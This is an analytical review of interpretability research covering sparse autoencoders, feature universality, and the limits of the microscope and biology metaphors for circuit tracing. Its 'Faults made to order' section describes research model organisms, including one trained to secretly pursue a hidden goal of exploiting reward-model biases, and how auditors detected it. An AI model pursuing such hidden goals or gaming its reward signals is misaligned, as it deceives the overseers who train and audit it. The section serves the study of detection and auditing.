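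In the ideal dictionary researchers conjectured, feature splitting would add detail and eventually stop. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They defined canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break into smaller units), and trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

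To test whether a dictionary was complete, they added entries from a longer one. Some entries improved the reconstruction, which meant the shorter dictionary had lacked their information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the shorter dictionary already covered. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The squared error fell from 2.72 in the smallest dictionary to 1.14 in the largest, so about 42% of the error remained even with 128 times as many entries. The last doubling in size reduced the error by only 0.07.

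To test whether dictionary entries could be broken into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", to describe the direction of each of 49,152 entries as a sum of a few items from a list of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Leask and colleagues explain such entries with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough, but a longer dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and describe a blue square with one entry instead of two.

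The meta-SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdowns were far from perfect. The rest may be information about Einstein that "famous German scientist" leaves out, in which case the entry is more than a combination. Even so, the result undermines the idea that longer dictionaries get steadily closer to basic units. In these experiments, shorter dictionaries missed information, but lengthening them added entries that looked like compounds.

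The same saving can also make a simple entry unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe a problem called feature absorption, using the example of an entry for words that start with S. When the dictionary also has an entry for the word "short", that entry's direction can include the "starts with S" direction. The "short" entry then represents both features, and the general entry stays off for "short", where it should be on. A reader of an everyday dictionary would not expect the definition of "mammal" to stop applying to dogs because "dog" has an entry. For anyone who wants to use an entry to detect a concept, these gaps matter more than the extra entries, because the entry misses particular cases that its label covers.

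### Different lists from different starting points

SAE training starts from random weights. If there were one correct list of features and the method found it, different starting weights would lead to the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of their weights was at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees or less. This threshold is lenient because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

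Only 30% of entries were shared for SAEs with about 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 entries on the much smaller Pythia 160M. In a typical one of nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of entries had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched entries were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Each dictionary was thus missing understandable entries that another had.

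The overlap also depends on the SAE's design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older kind of penalty than with top-k, and they mention earlier studies in which over 90% of entries matched between smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, whereas someone hoping for a complete dictionary would want the overlap to grow with size.

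These results seem to conflict with some of Anthropic's better evidence. Bricken and colleagues trained two separate transformers and matched each dictionary entry from the first with the closest entry from the second. The activations of matched entries had a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. The two teams used different measures and different SAE designs, so both results can be right. But half the entries had matches weaker than 0.72, and the earlier paper examined in detail only features that were easy to define, such as Arabic and DNA sequences, which one would expect to recur.

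In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that supports part of the original hope. They estimated how likely each entry was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable entries were mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. Some unstable entries nevertheless reflected a group of dimensions that recurred across runs but that different SAEs divided up differently.

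One surveyor may describe positions on a map by how far north and east they are, and another by how far north-east and north-west. The two surveyors share no directions, yet each can describe every position on the plane. Similarly, two SAEs could recover the same plane without sharing any dictionary entries. The dictionary metaphor directs attention to entries, and researchers who count matching ones would record a complete failure even though the same plane recurs in both SAEs.

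### Features that are not single directions

The days of the week may be an example of this. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), found that language models arrange the days in a circle. This helps with arithmetic, since moving two days ahead is the same turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. Seven separate dictionary entries could identify the day, but because their order carries no meaning, they would not record that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. A researcher who read the entries one at a time would therefore miss the circle, which explains the calculation. Engels and colleagues did find it using SAEs, but they had to look at groups of entries together.

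Bricken and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that such shapes might exist and might explain why features keep splitting. If a network represents something as a continuous curve, a longer dictionary can always divide the curve into shorter pieces, and there is no correct number of pieces.

Hindupur and colleagues made the most general argument about what SAEs miss. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), they showed that every SAE design has built-in assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts. In the standard design, an entry turns on when the activations cross a flat boundary, so the design suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. A top-k SAE allows the same number of active entries for every input, although concepts that vary in more ways need more entries to describe. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, each design had trouble with concepts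 that broke its assumptions. The researchers then built an SAE designed to avoid both limitations, and it found concepts that the others had missed.

This is stronger evidence of a blind spot than a difference between two SAEs trained from different random starts. Researchers can detect instability by training the same SAE again, but a hundred SAEs of one design could all learn the same features and miss the same concept. Here the dictionary framing seems to have influenced researchers mainly through the software. A researcher unfamiliar with the metaphor would still inherit its assumptions by downloading a standard SAE.

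### Poor at known concepts, better at unknown ones

In 2025 several groups tested whether SAEs, even as imperfect dictionaries, were better than simpler methods on practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to recognise prompts with harmful intent, some using all of a model's activations and others using only a selection of SAE entries. They reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025) that the SAE-based classifiers did clearly worse on kinds of prompts not seen in training. The team gave SAEs a lower priority, and Nanda later described a broader change of strategy in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

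*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) made a wider comparison, on 113 classification datasets. It focused on conditions where a good list of concepts should help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAEs won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. The benchmark *AxBench* also found that simple methods beat SAEs at steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations), though *Methodological disaster zone*, a page of comic verse about the field, cites a reply reporting that SAEs can win.

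The classification results count much more against the everyday sense of "dictionary" than against the signal-processing sense, in which an entry is only a convenient component. If a model stored "harmful intent" as one feature and the SAE had an entry for it, that entry should have worked in unfamiliar situations at least as well as a classifier fitted to a limited set of examples. Absorption may partly explain why it didn't.

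The best defence of SAEs is that these comparisons tested them on the wrong task. Peng and colleagues argue this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Someone who can already name a concept and label examples of it can train a classifier directly. An SAE needs no labels, so it can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues, for example, expected at most one base64 entry but found three, and learned from the extra two that the model distinguishes between kinds of base64. Movva and colleagues applied SAEs to collections of text and had a language model describe the entries that best predicted an outcome, such as which headlines people clicked on. They found some patterns that earlier studies of the same data had missed.

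When SAEs are used for discovery, it matters little that two of them give different lists of features. A researcher can train several and follow up anything interesting with an independent test, as Bricken and colleagues did when they decoded the base64 strings. But the original safety argument depended on having a complete list, and discovering some features is no substitute. Although finding an unexpected feature for deception would be valuable, failing to find one would be little evidence that the model can't deceive.

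Researchers still use SAEs. In 2026, Barez and colleagues called them a standard tool, best suited to exploration, and recommended reporting how stable their features are across training runs. Much of that year's research on SAEs has been about how to evaluate them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among SAE features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE can function well without having reproducible features, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines. Cammarata's claim that neurons are already legible, if it holds up, would remove one of the main reasons for training SAEs. Finding interpretable SAE features doesn't settle whether he is right because, as Barez and colleagues note, SAEs can also find such features in networks without superposition.

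Some researchers have also tried to change the model so that the dictionary metaphor fits it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method that trains a language model and an SAE together and forces the SAE's directions to be close to perpendicular, so that each activation has only one description in terms of the dictionary. Like the sparse networks of Gao and colleagues, such a model fits the metaphor because researchers trained it to, so it doesn't show how well the metaphor fits ordinary models.

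Anthropic uses SAEs in safety audits. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers take transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly and look for active features, such as those for distress or awareness of being evaluated. The main complaint is that even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them "boring" because they concern syntax or particular words.

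One remedy is to average a model's activations over a whole message and train the SAE on the averages. In a test on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest entries in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest entry in the SAE trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles. The entries from the SAE trained on averages were worse for telling ten messages apart (74% correct, compared with 95%), but a language model judge preferred them as descriptions of the whole message 77% of the time.

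## What follows from studying a model as if it were an organism?

Lindsey and colleagues still compared features to cells in 2025. The comparison goes back to *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues modelled their three claims on three by Theodor Schwann. Schwann held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism, and that cells form out of loose material, much as crystals do. The first two claims survive in modern biology, but the third was, as Olah and colleagues put it, "horribly wrong".

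*Zoom In* deliberately mentions the mistake about where cells come from, arguing that a bold claim can be worth stating even if it later turns out to be false. The essay borrows biology's account of what bodies consist of but makes no corresponding claim about where features come from. Its third claim is instead universality, the idea that similar features and circuits form in different models.

### Natural science as the standard

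Olah and colleagues used the work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, to defend their preference for natural science over benchmarks and user studies. Kuhn described fields that have no paradigm, or shared way of working, and the group thought interpretability was one of them. Benchmarks and user studies measure whether a method is useful, not whether a statement about the network is true. A natural scientist would test the statement, but a whole network is so complicated that people struggle to say anything both general and true about it. The group therefore studied circuits small enough that a test could show a claim about one to be false. They hoped that people could later combine these small claims into claims about a model's overall behaviour.

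Five years later, Lindsey and colleagues still called the field "pre-paradigmatic", but they proposed a looser standard: the best way to judge a method is through qualitative investigation, just as people judge a microscope by what they discover with it. This standard is looser because a wrong prediction can refute a claim about a circuit, but it is hard to imagine what would refute the claim that a discovery is interesting. Kuhn also regarded the lack of a paradigm as a handicap, so it is an odd reason to accept weaker evidence. In practice, Lindsey and colleagues tested their individual claims more strictly than their standard required.

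### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When given a sentence to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model supplies "Austin". It might work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the answer. The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram that shows how features influence one another. They calculated it on a more readable network that imitates the model. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps.

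The graph describes an imitation of Haiku, so the researchers also tested Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

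The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would give no reason to expect Sacramento. The researchers had also fixed their labels for the features before measuring any effects. Some of the other measurements are weaker evidence, because the procedure holds earlier layers at chosen values, so effects there agree with the graph automatically. The researchers rely most on changes in the model's answers.

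### A rhyme chosen early

In the best-known case, a model received a line of verse ending in "grab it" and added a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing the line word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line ended in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green" there, it ended in "green". The same changes at other positions had no effect. The early features also made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line, which set up a comparison with a rabbit.

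The researchers then planted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time. The model can therefore use a word planted in advance, but the experiment doesn't measure how often it picks one by itself. The researchers found features for such words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or their tool may have missed the plan.

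The biological framing probably helped with discoveries like this one, because it encouraged people to look without a fixed idea of what they would find. Arithmetic is another example. To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations side by side, one giving a total near 92 and the other a last digit of 5, and combines them into 95. An engineer would probably look for the method that children learn, adding the ones and carrying. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in citations of scientific journals, where no arithmetic benchmark would have led anyone to look. Volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 appeared in 1995, and the feature helps the model predict the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

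### How far a good case carries

The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples success cases and a "biased sample", and they did not register their hypotheses in advance. They disclose all this, so the overclaim comes later, when somebody repeats that the model plans its rhymes but leaves out how the researchers chose the examples.

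A biologist can learn a lot from one dissection because members of a species inherit the same organs, but nothing comparable guarantees that two prompts trigger the same mechanism, even in one model. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

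The comparison with cells also suggests that features are natural kinds, categories that exist whether or not anyone names them. But the researchers sorted the features into groups by hand. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to law and government in Texas. That detail matters little for the question about Dallas but could matter a lot for another, and someone else might reasonably have put the feature in a group about law. The researchers' warning not to take the cell analogy literally covers this problem, but a reader who sees only a diagram with a box marked "Texas" has no way to notice it.

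### Growth without a history

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says outsiders are surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. The trope that language models are grown, not built, accounts for this lack of understanding. If a model grows, its growth ought to be worth studying. Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution in their introduction, yet nearly all their case studies examine only the finished model.

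Naomi Saphra criticized this habit in 2023, in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*. Her first example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries Europeans admired the nesting bird as a generous host, until the study of evolution showed that it was being tricked. A structure in a trained network can mislead people in the same way. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful early in training but idle by the end, or it may be a side effect that never did anything. Saphra points out that ablation may not expose such cases, because interventions put a network into unfamiliar states, in which it may behave erratically whether or not the ablated part is important.

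The problem came up in her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starts, and the resulting models fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar examples differently. The clusters might have been different solutions, or one might have been a stage on the way to the other, and the team could not tell which from the finished models. Copies saved during training showed that some models did move to the better cluster, while those at the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it.

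Saphra recommends running any analysis on several such copies. This takes little effort because developers can save a network at any moment in its training, whereas biologists have to reconstruct an animal's past from fossils and living relatives. She also limits her argument, acknowledging that people knew long before Darwin that eyes see, and that causal claims need experiments whatever the history. Two years later, in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), she went further and said that people who don't understand a model's origins don't understand why anything in it works. Schwann is a counterexample to this stronger claim, since he was right that living things consist of cells but wrong about how cells form.

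Some researchers who used the biological framing did pay attention to training. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described a visible bump in a language model's loss curve during training when induction heads form, and speculated that many other circuits might each come with their own drop in loss. Other researchers have mainly studied how models develop during training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes a shift from analysing trained models to following the training process.

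Timaeus, a research group that appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, tracks a number called the local learning coefficient. It measures, roughly, how many independent ways of changing the weights would make the network's predictions worse. A sudden change in this number can reveal an internal reorganisation that would otherwise be invisible. The group has applied its techniques to models with 7 billion parameters. The coefficient comes from a statistical theory of learning, so this research seems to have taken mostly a name, rather than a method, from embryology.

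### Faults made to order

Medical researchers study diseases in mice bred to develop them. AI safety researchers have borrowed the idea and now usually use "model organism" to mean a language model that they have trained to show a fault, such as deceiving its users. OpenAI's "model organisms" of 2020 were ordinary networks, so they were at least a sample of what training produces. But a fault that researchers deliberately put into a network may not resemble one that arises by itself.

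Lindsey et al. examined a model that colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. It had learned from invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured poems that end with an extra verse about the poem. After further training on some of the biases, the model began to cater to others that it had only read about. One of the features for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the conversational formatting. They suggested that auditors look for features that are constantly active in this way. When the researchers suppressed the bias features at the end of one poem, the probability of an extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

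That is good advice only if a goal that arose naturally would be just as conspicuous. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms, 20 of which had learned false facts, and found the traces its title describes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that such traces help automated auditors work out what the training was for. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) found that the way researchers train an organism also strongly affects how interpretable it is. According to *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, most of the organisms tested had much less consistent preferences than the models they came from, and some followed instructions less well even when they matched the original models on standard benchmarks.

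These findings weaken one of the main arguments for model organisms. The post *three types of model organism* separates natural ones, which imitate ways that real training might go wrong, from worst-case ones, which researchers make as troublesome as they can. Researchers hope that a safety method that works on a worst-case organism will also work on a real model, because the organism is the harder problem. That may be true when the goal is to prevent bad behaviour, but the traces of narrow training could make bad behaviour easier to detect in the organism than in a real model. An auditor who succeeds with the organism may then fail with a model whose fault developed gradually.

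*How to train your model organism* proposes checking whether an organism's activations and written reasoning look natural before drawing conclusions from it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that many studies of deception, sycophancy and similar faults rest on ambiguous concepts and need stronger evidence before anyone uses them to decide on regulation or model release.

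### Do different models have the same parts?

Biologists can apply what they learn from fruit flies to other animals because the animals share ancestry. Olah and colleagues saw that their own approach would benefit if findings carried over between neural networks in a similar way. They asked readers to imagine that every species had cells with completely different contents. People might then study the cells of a few important species rather than cells in general. If features and circuits recur across models, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of them. If not, they would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

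The evidence from neurons is discouraging. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made the comparison as favourable as they could by using five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the best correlation that random mixtures of neurons reached. They counted a neuron as universal if this difference, averaged across the other four versions, was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified, and in the small one about 4% did.

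The threshold is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, but if so few neurons match under these conditions, a large share is unlikely to match between unrelated models. Most of the universal neurons had clear meanings. One, for example, responds when the previous token contains a comma. The non-universal neurons may have clear meanings too. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, and that also holds for GPT-2, then most readable neurons have no close counterpart even in a network that differs only in its starting weights.

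In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models up to 50 times each and compared where the attention heads attend. In one eight-layer model, heads in the first layer scored about 1.0, a perfect match, and those in the fifth about 0.70. In deeper layers, the heads that varied most between training runs also tended to be more important. This variation counts against the hope of finding the same circuit in every model. But the residual stream varied much less, and a common technique that keeps weights small during training made the heads more alike across runs. How similar models are therefore depends partly on training choices that have little effect on performance.

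Features may recur even where neurons and heads do not, but it is hard to tell. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries for the same model can differ, so a mismatch between two models may come from the dictionaries rather than the models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore paired features that are active on the same tokens and compared how they are arranged in each model. They found very similar arrangements, especially in middle layers. But they had first discarded features for punctuation and the like, as well as pairs whose strongest examples had no word in common, which raised the similarity scores considerably. Their result also does not show how many features match.

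Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four models from different developers. It explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as four separate dictionaries did. But training rewards the models for using the same entries, so the result shows only that a shared dictionary is possible, which is all the researchers claim. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also trains a shared dictionary, and compares the inputs that most strongly activate each feature in different models. Among 590 candidate features, the median overlap was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical inputs. The paper acknowledges that the examples it shows come from a group with high overlap.

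Huh and colleagues proposed the boldest form of universality, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. It holds that as models grow, they converge on a single way of representing the world, whether they learn from text or pictures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the usual similarity measurements are biased towards large models. Layers with more units get higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers also often report only the most similar pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from (two 12-layer models have 144, and two 48-layer models have 2,304).

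To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, pairing one model's activations for one item with the other model's activations for an unrelated item, and measured how high the scores still were. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still tended to agree on which items are most similar to a given item, but not on how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can itself remove the convergence, so the question remains open.

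Models can also do the same task in different ways. Lindsey and colleagues cite work on small transformers that learned clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Researchers explained some of these networks with one algorithm and networks of a different design with another. In larger language models, one team found a version of the first algorithm, another found a collection of rules of thumb, and Lindsey and colleagues found their two parallel calculations. Some of this variety may come from the researchers' tools, but models that add correctly clearly do not have to share a mechanism.

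*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges an assumption behind the search for universality, namely that all systems approach one best representation and any differences are noise. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal senses it. Bats and bees sense different things because they live in different ways, so biology gives reasons to expect variety as well as uniformity. Olah and colleagues started from the cell, which all living things share. If they had started from sense organs, they might have predicted much less universality.

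## Do interpretability tools show what is there, as a microscope does?

Researchers who compare the features of two models have usually seen those features only through tools they trained themselves. Describing such a tool as a microscope makes it sound more direct than it is, because people generally trust a microscope to show what is on the slide.

### From cork to language models

Olah and colleagues open *Zoom In* with the history of magnification. In *Micrographia* (1665), Robert Hooke drew what he had seen through an early microscope, including the small compartments in cork that he named cells. *Zoom In* argues that science has often changed direction when it "zoomed in", gaining new objects of study as well as precision. Cell biology, for example, is not just more careful zoology. The paper suggests that pictures of what excites individual neurons might be a first glimpse of a similar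 new world. Hooke's observation was less direct than the example implies, however, because he had to shave off a thin slice of cork before he could see anything, and he then saw the walls of dead, empty cells.

Labs soon began naming products after the microscope. OpenAI released its Microscope in 2020, and in 2024 Google DeepMind called its public collection of sparse autoencoders Gemma Scope. Anthropic announced in March 2025 that it was trying to build an "AI microscope". A month later Dario Amodei described the goal as an MRI for AI, a scan that could reveal a wide range of faults in a model. The 2019 idea of "microscope AI", which uses a trained network to study the world, still has a section in the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues.

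"Lens" is now a common name for tools that turn activations into words. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. A language model's last step converts the final list of numbers into a score for each token, and the logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains that this shows which token the model would guess if it stopped there, but only if early layers arrange information the same way the last one does. Anthropic's Jacobian lens of July 2026 corrects for differences between layers. By October, other researchers had refined it into the R-lens and the J++ lens.

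The research papers are more cautious than these names, though not consistently. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) promises in its subtitle to reveal a model's computations, but warns that its approach "is indirect" because it studies an imitation of the model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) calls the same method a way "to trace the thoughts" of a model, then adds that the resulting graphs "(partially) reveal" its steps. Even the company's earlier "AI microscope" announcement warned that some of the mechanisms might be artefacts of the tools.

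In its introduction, the paper on the Jacobian lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls its measurements "a window into a model's thought processes" and the lens "an imperfect tool". Anthropic's post about the paper, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), opens with the reader's own brain, which controls breathing and posture without the reader noticing. *J-Space*, an article from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, asks in its subtitle whether the lens is "Yet Another LLM Mind Reader?", though the article cautions against calling anything in the model conscious. People who read the full texts will mostly find the caveats, but someone who hears only "microscope", "window" or "mind reader" would not guess that an imitation of the model might be involved.

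### What stands between the viewer and the model

The comparison with a microscope suggests that observing an object doesn't change it, that the image shows the object itself, and that a better instrument shows the same thing in more detail. The first is true of neural networks, because software can copy activations without changing them, whereas biologists often have to kill, slice and stain a cell. But the other two don't fit well with circuit tracing, the method Lindsey and colleagues used for their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

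Circuit tracing begins with a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder uses only a few features at a time, as a sparse autoencoder does, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks with the transcoder and called the result a replacement model. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. With it, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original half the time on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

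Such a replacement is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust it separately for each prompt. They add an error term to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong, so if an MLP block outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4, they add 1. They also make the attention heads attend where they did in the original. The adjusted replacement then produces the original's output on that prompt, but it would do so however bad the transcoder was. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the match therefore does not show that the two networks work the same way.

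Researchers calculate the attribution graph on this adjusted replacement. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes without inputs, so nobody can trace them further back. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with garbled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled text were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

Holding attention fixed leaves other gaps in the graph. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature on option B but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention.

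A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so software prunes it. The usual settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. The settings also affect the graph's completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, while one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

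The researchers then group the remaining features by hand. When the model had to abbreviate the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. The researchers merged these features because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. They also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore stand for different sets of features on different prompts.

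The published diagrams simplify the graphs further. They leave out parts that are necessary but dull, so the researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain. Like an anatomist's drawing, such a diagram can be accurate and useful, but it shows only what someone chose to include.

A better tool may also produce a different structure rather than a more detailed one. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and compared two kinds of transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a path of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read but hides a process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another across layers. If that process occurs in the model itself, the simpler graph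 misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

Larger transcoders reproduced the model's outputs more often. But when the researchers made the same change in the adjusted replacement and in the original model, the effects differed more in size with larger transcoders, and seemed to differ slightly more in direction too. So matching more of a model's outputs does not necessarily mean matching its mechanism.

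### Right answers by a different method

An imitation is mechanistically unfaithful if it gets the same results as the original by different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms put a list into the same order. Olah admits underestimating how much changed when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what the activations contain, and a clumsy description may still be true. But researchers use a transcoder to explain how the model computes something, so they can end up with a simple but false explanation.

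To demonstrate the problem, Olah used a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, with one unit for each input's positive values and another for its negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these units. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single repeated example, with the first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this example and produced the whole output at once, because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three. The original network has no such feature and processes that example the same way as any other.

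A small change to the input shows how the memorised feature differs from the original. The original leaves both (1, 1, 1) and (1.1, 1, 1) unchanged. If the memorised feature adds the three inputs, subtracts 2, and sends the result to all three outputs, it also leaves (1, 1, 1) unchanged, but it turns (1.1, 1, 1) into (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Olah therefore added a penalty for responding to small changes differently from the original, and the memorised feature disappeared. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, because Olah expects superposition to blur these responses.

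Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps in a network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built two-layer network that answers yes if exactly one of a and b is on and exactly one of c and d is on. The first layer works out what the two conditions need, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's output for all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer. Its eight first-layer features formed a lookup table, so a graph based on it would show the answer coming straight from the inputs. The training penalty encourages this, because a feature that is already active can contribute to later layers with little added penalty.

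The same bias could affect the example in which Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues read the direct link from Dallas to Austin as a shortcut inside the model, but there is some reason to doubt that link, because the bias tends to remove intermediate steps rather than add them. For the same reason, the bias doesn't cast doubt on the finding that the model represents Texas on the way.

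The evidence that this happens in real language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained together in the same way, did not show this imbalance. In Gemma 2, nearly all the cross-layer features' influence on the model's top prediction came from the first two layers, while the per-layer features' influence was spread fairly evenly across layers.

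One reader objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on some. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods. The reader's standard is enough for predicting what a model will do, but an auditor checking whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal steps needs to know which method the model uses.

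The problem also arises without transcoders. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues on sparse networks, but also presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not match what the networks compute. Even when people can read a network, a circuit extracted from it can still be misleading.

### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

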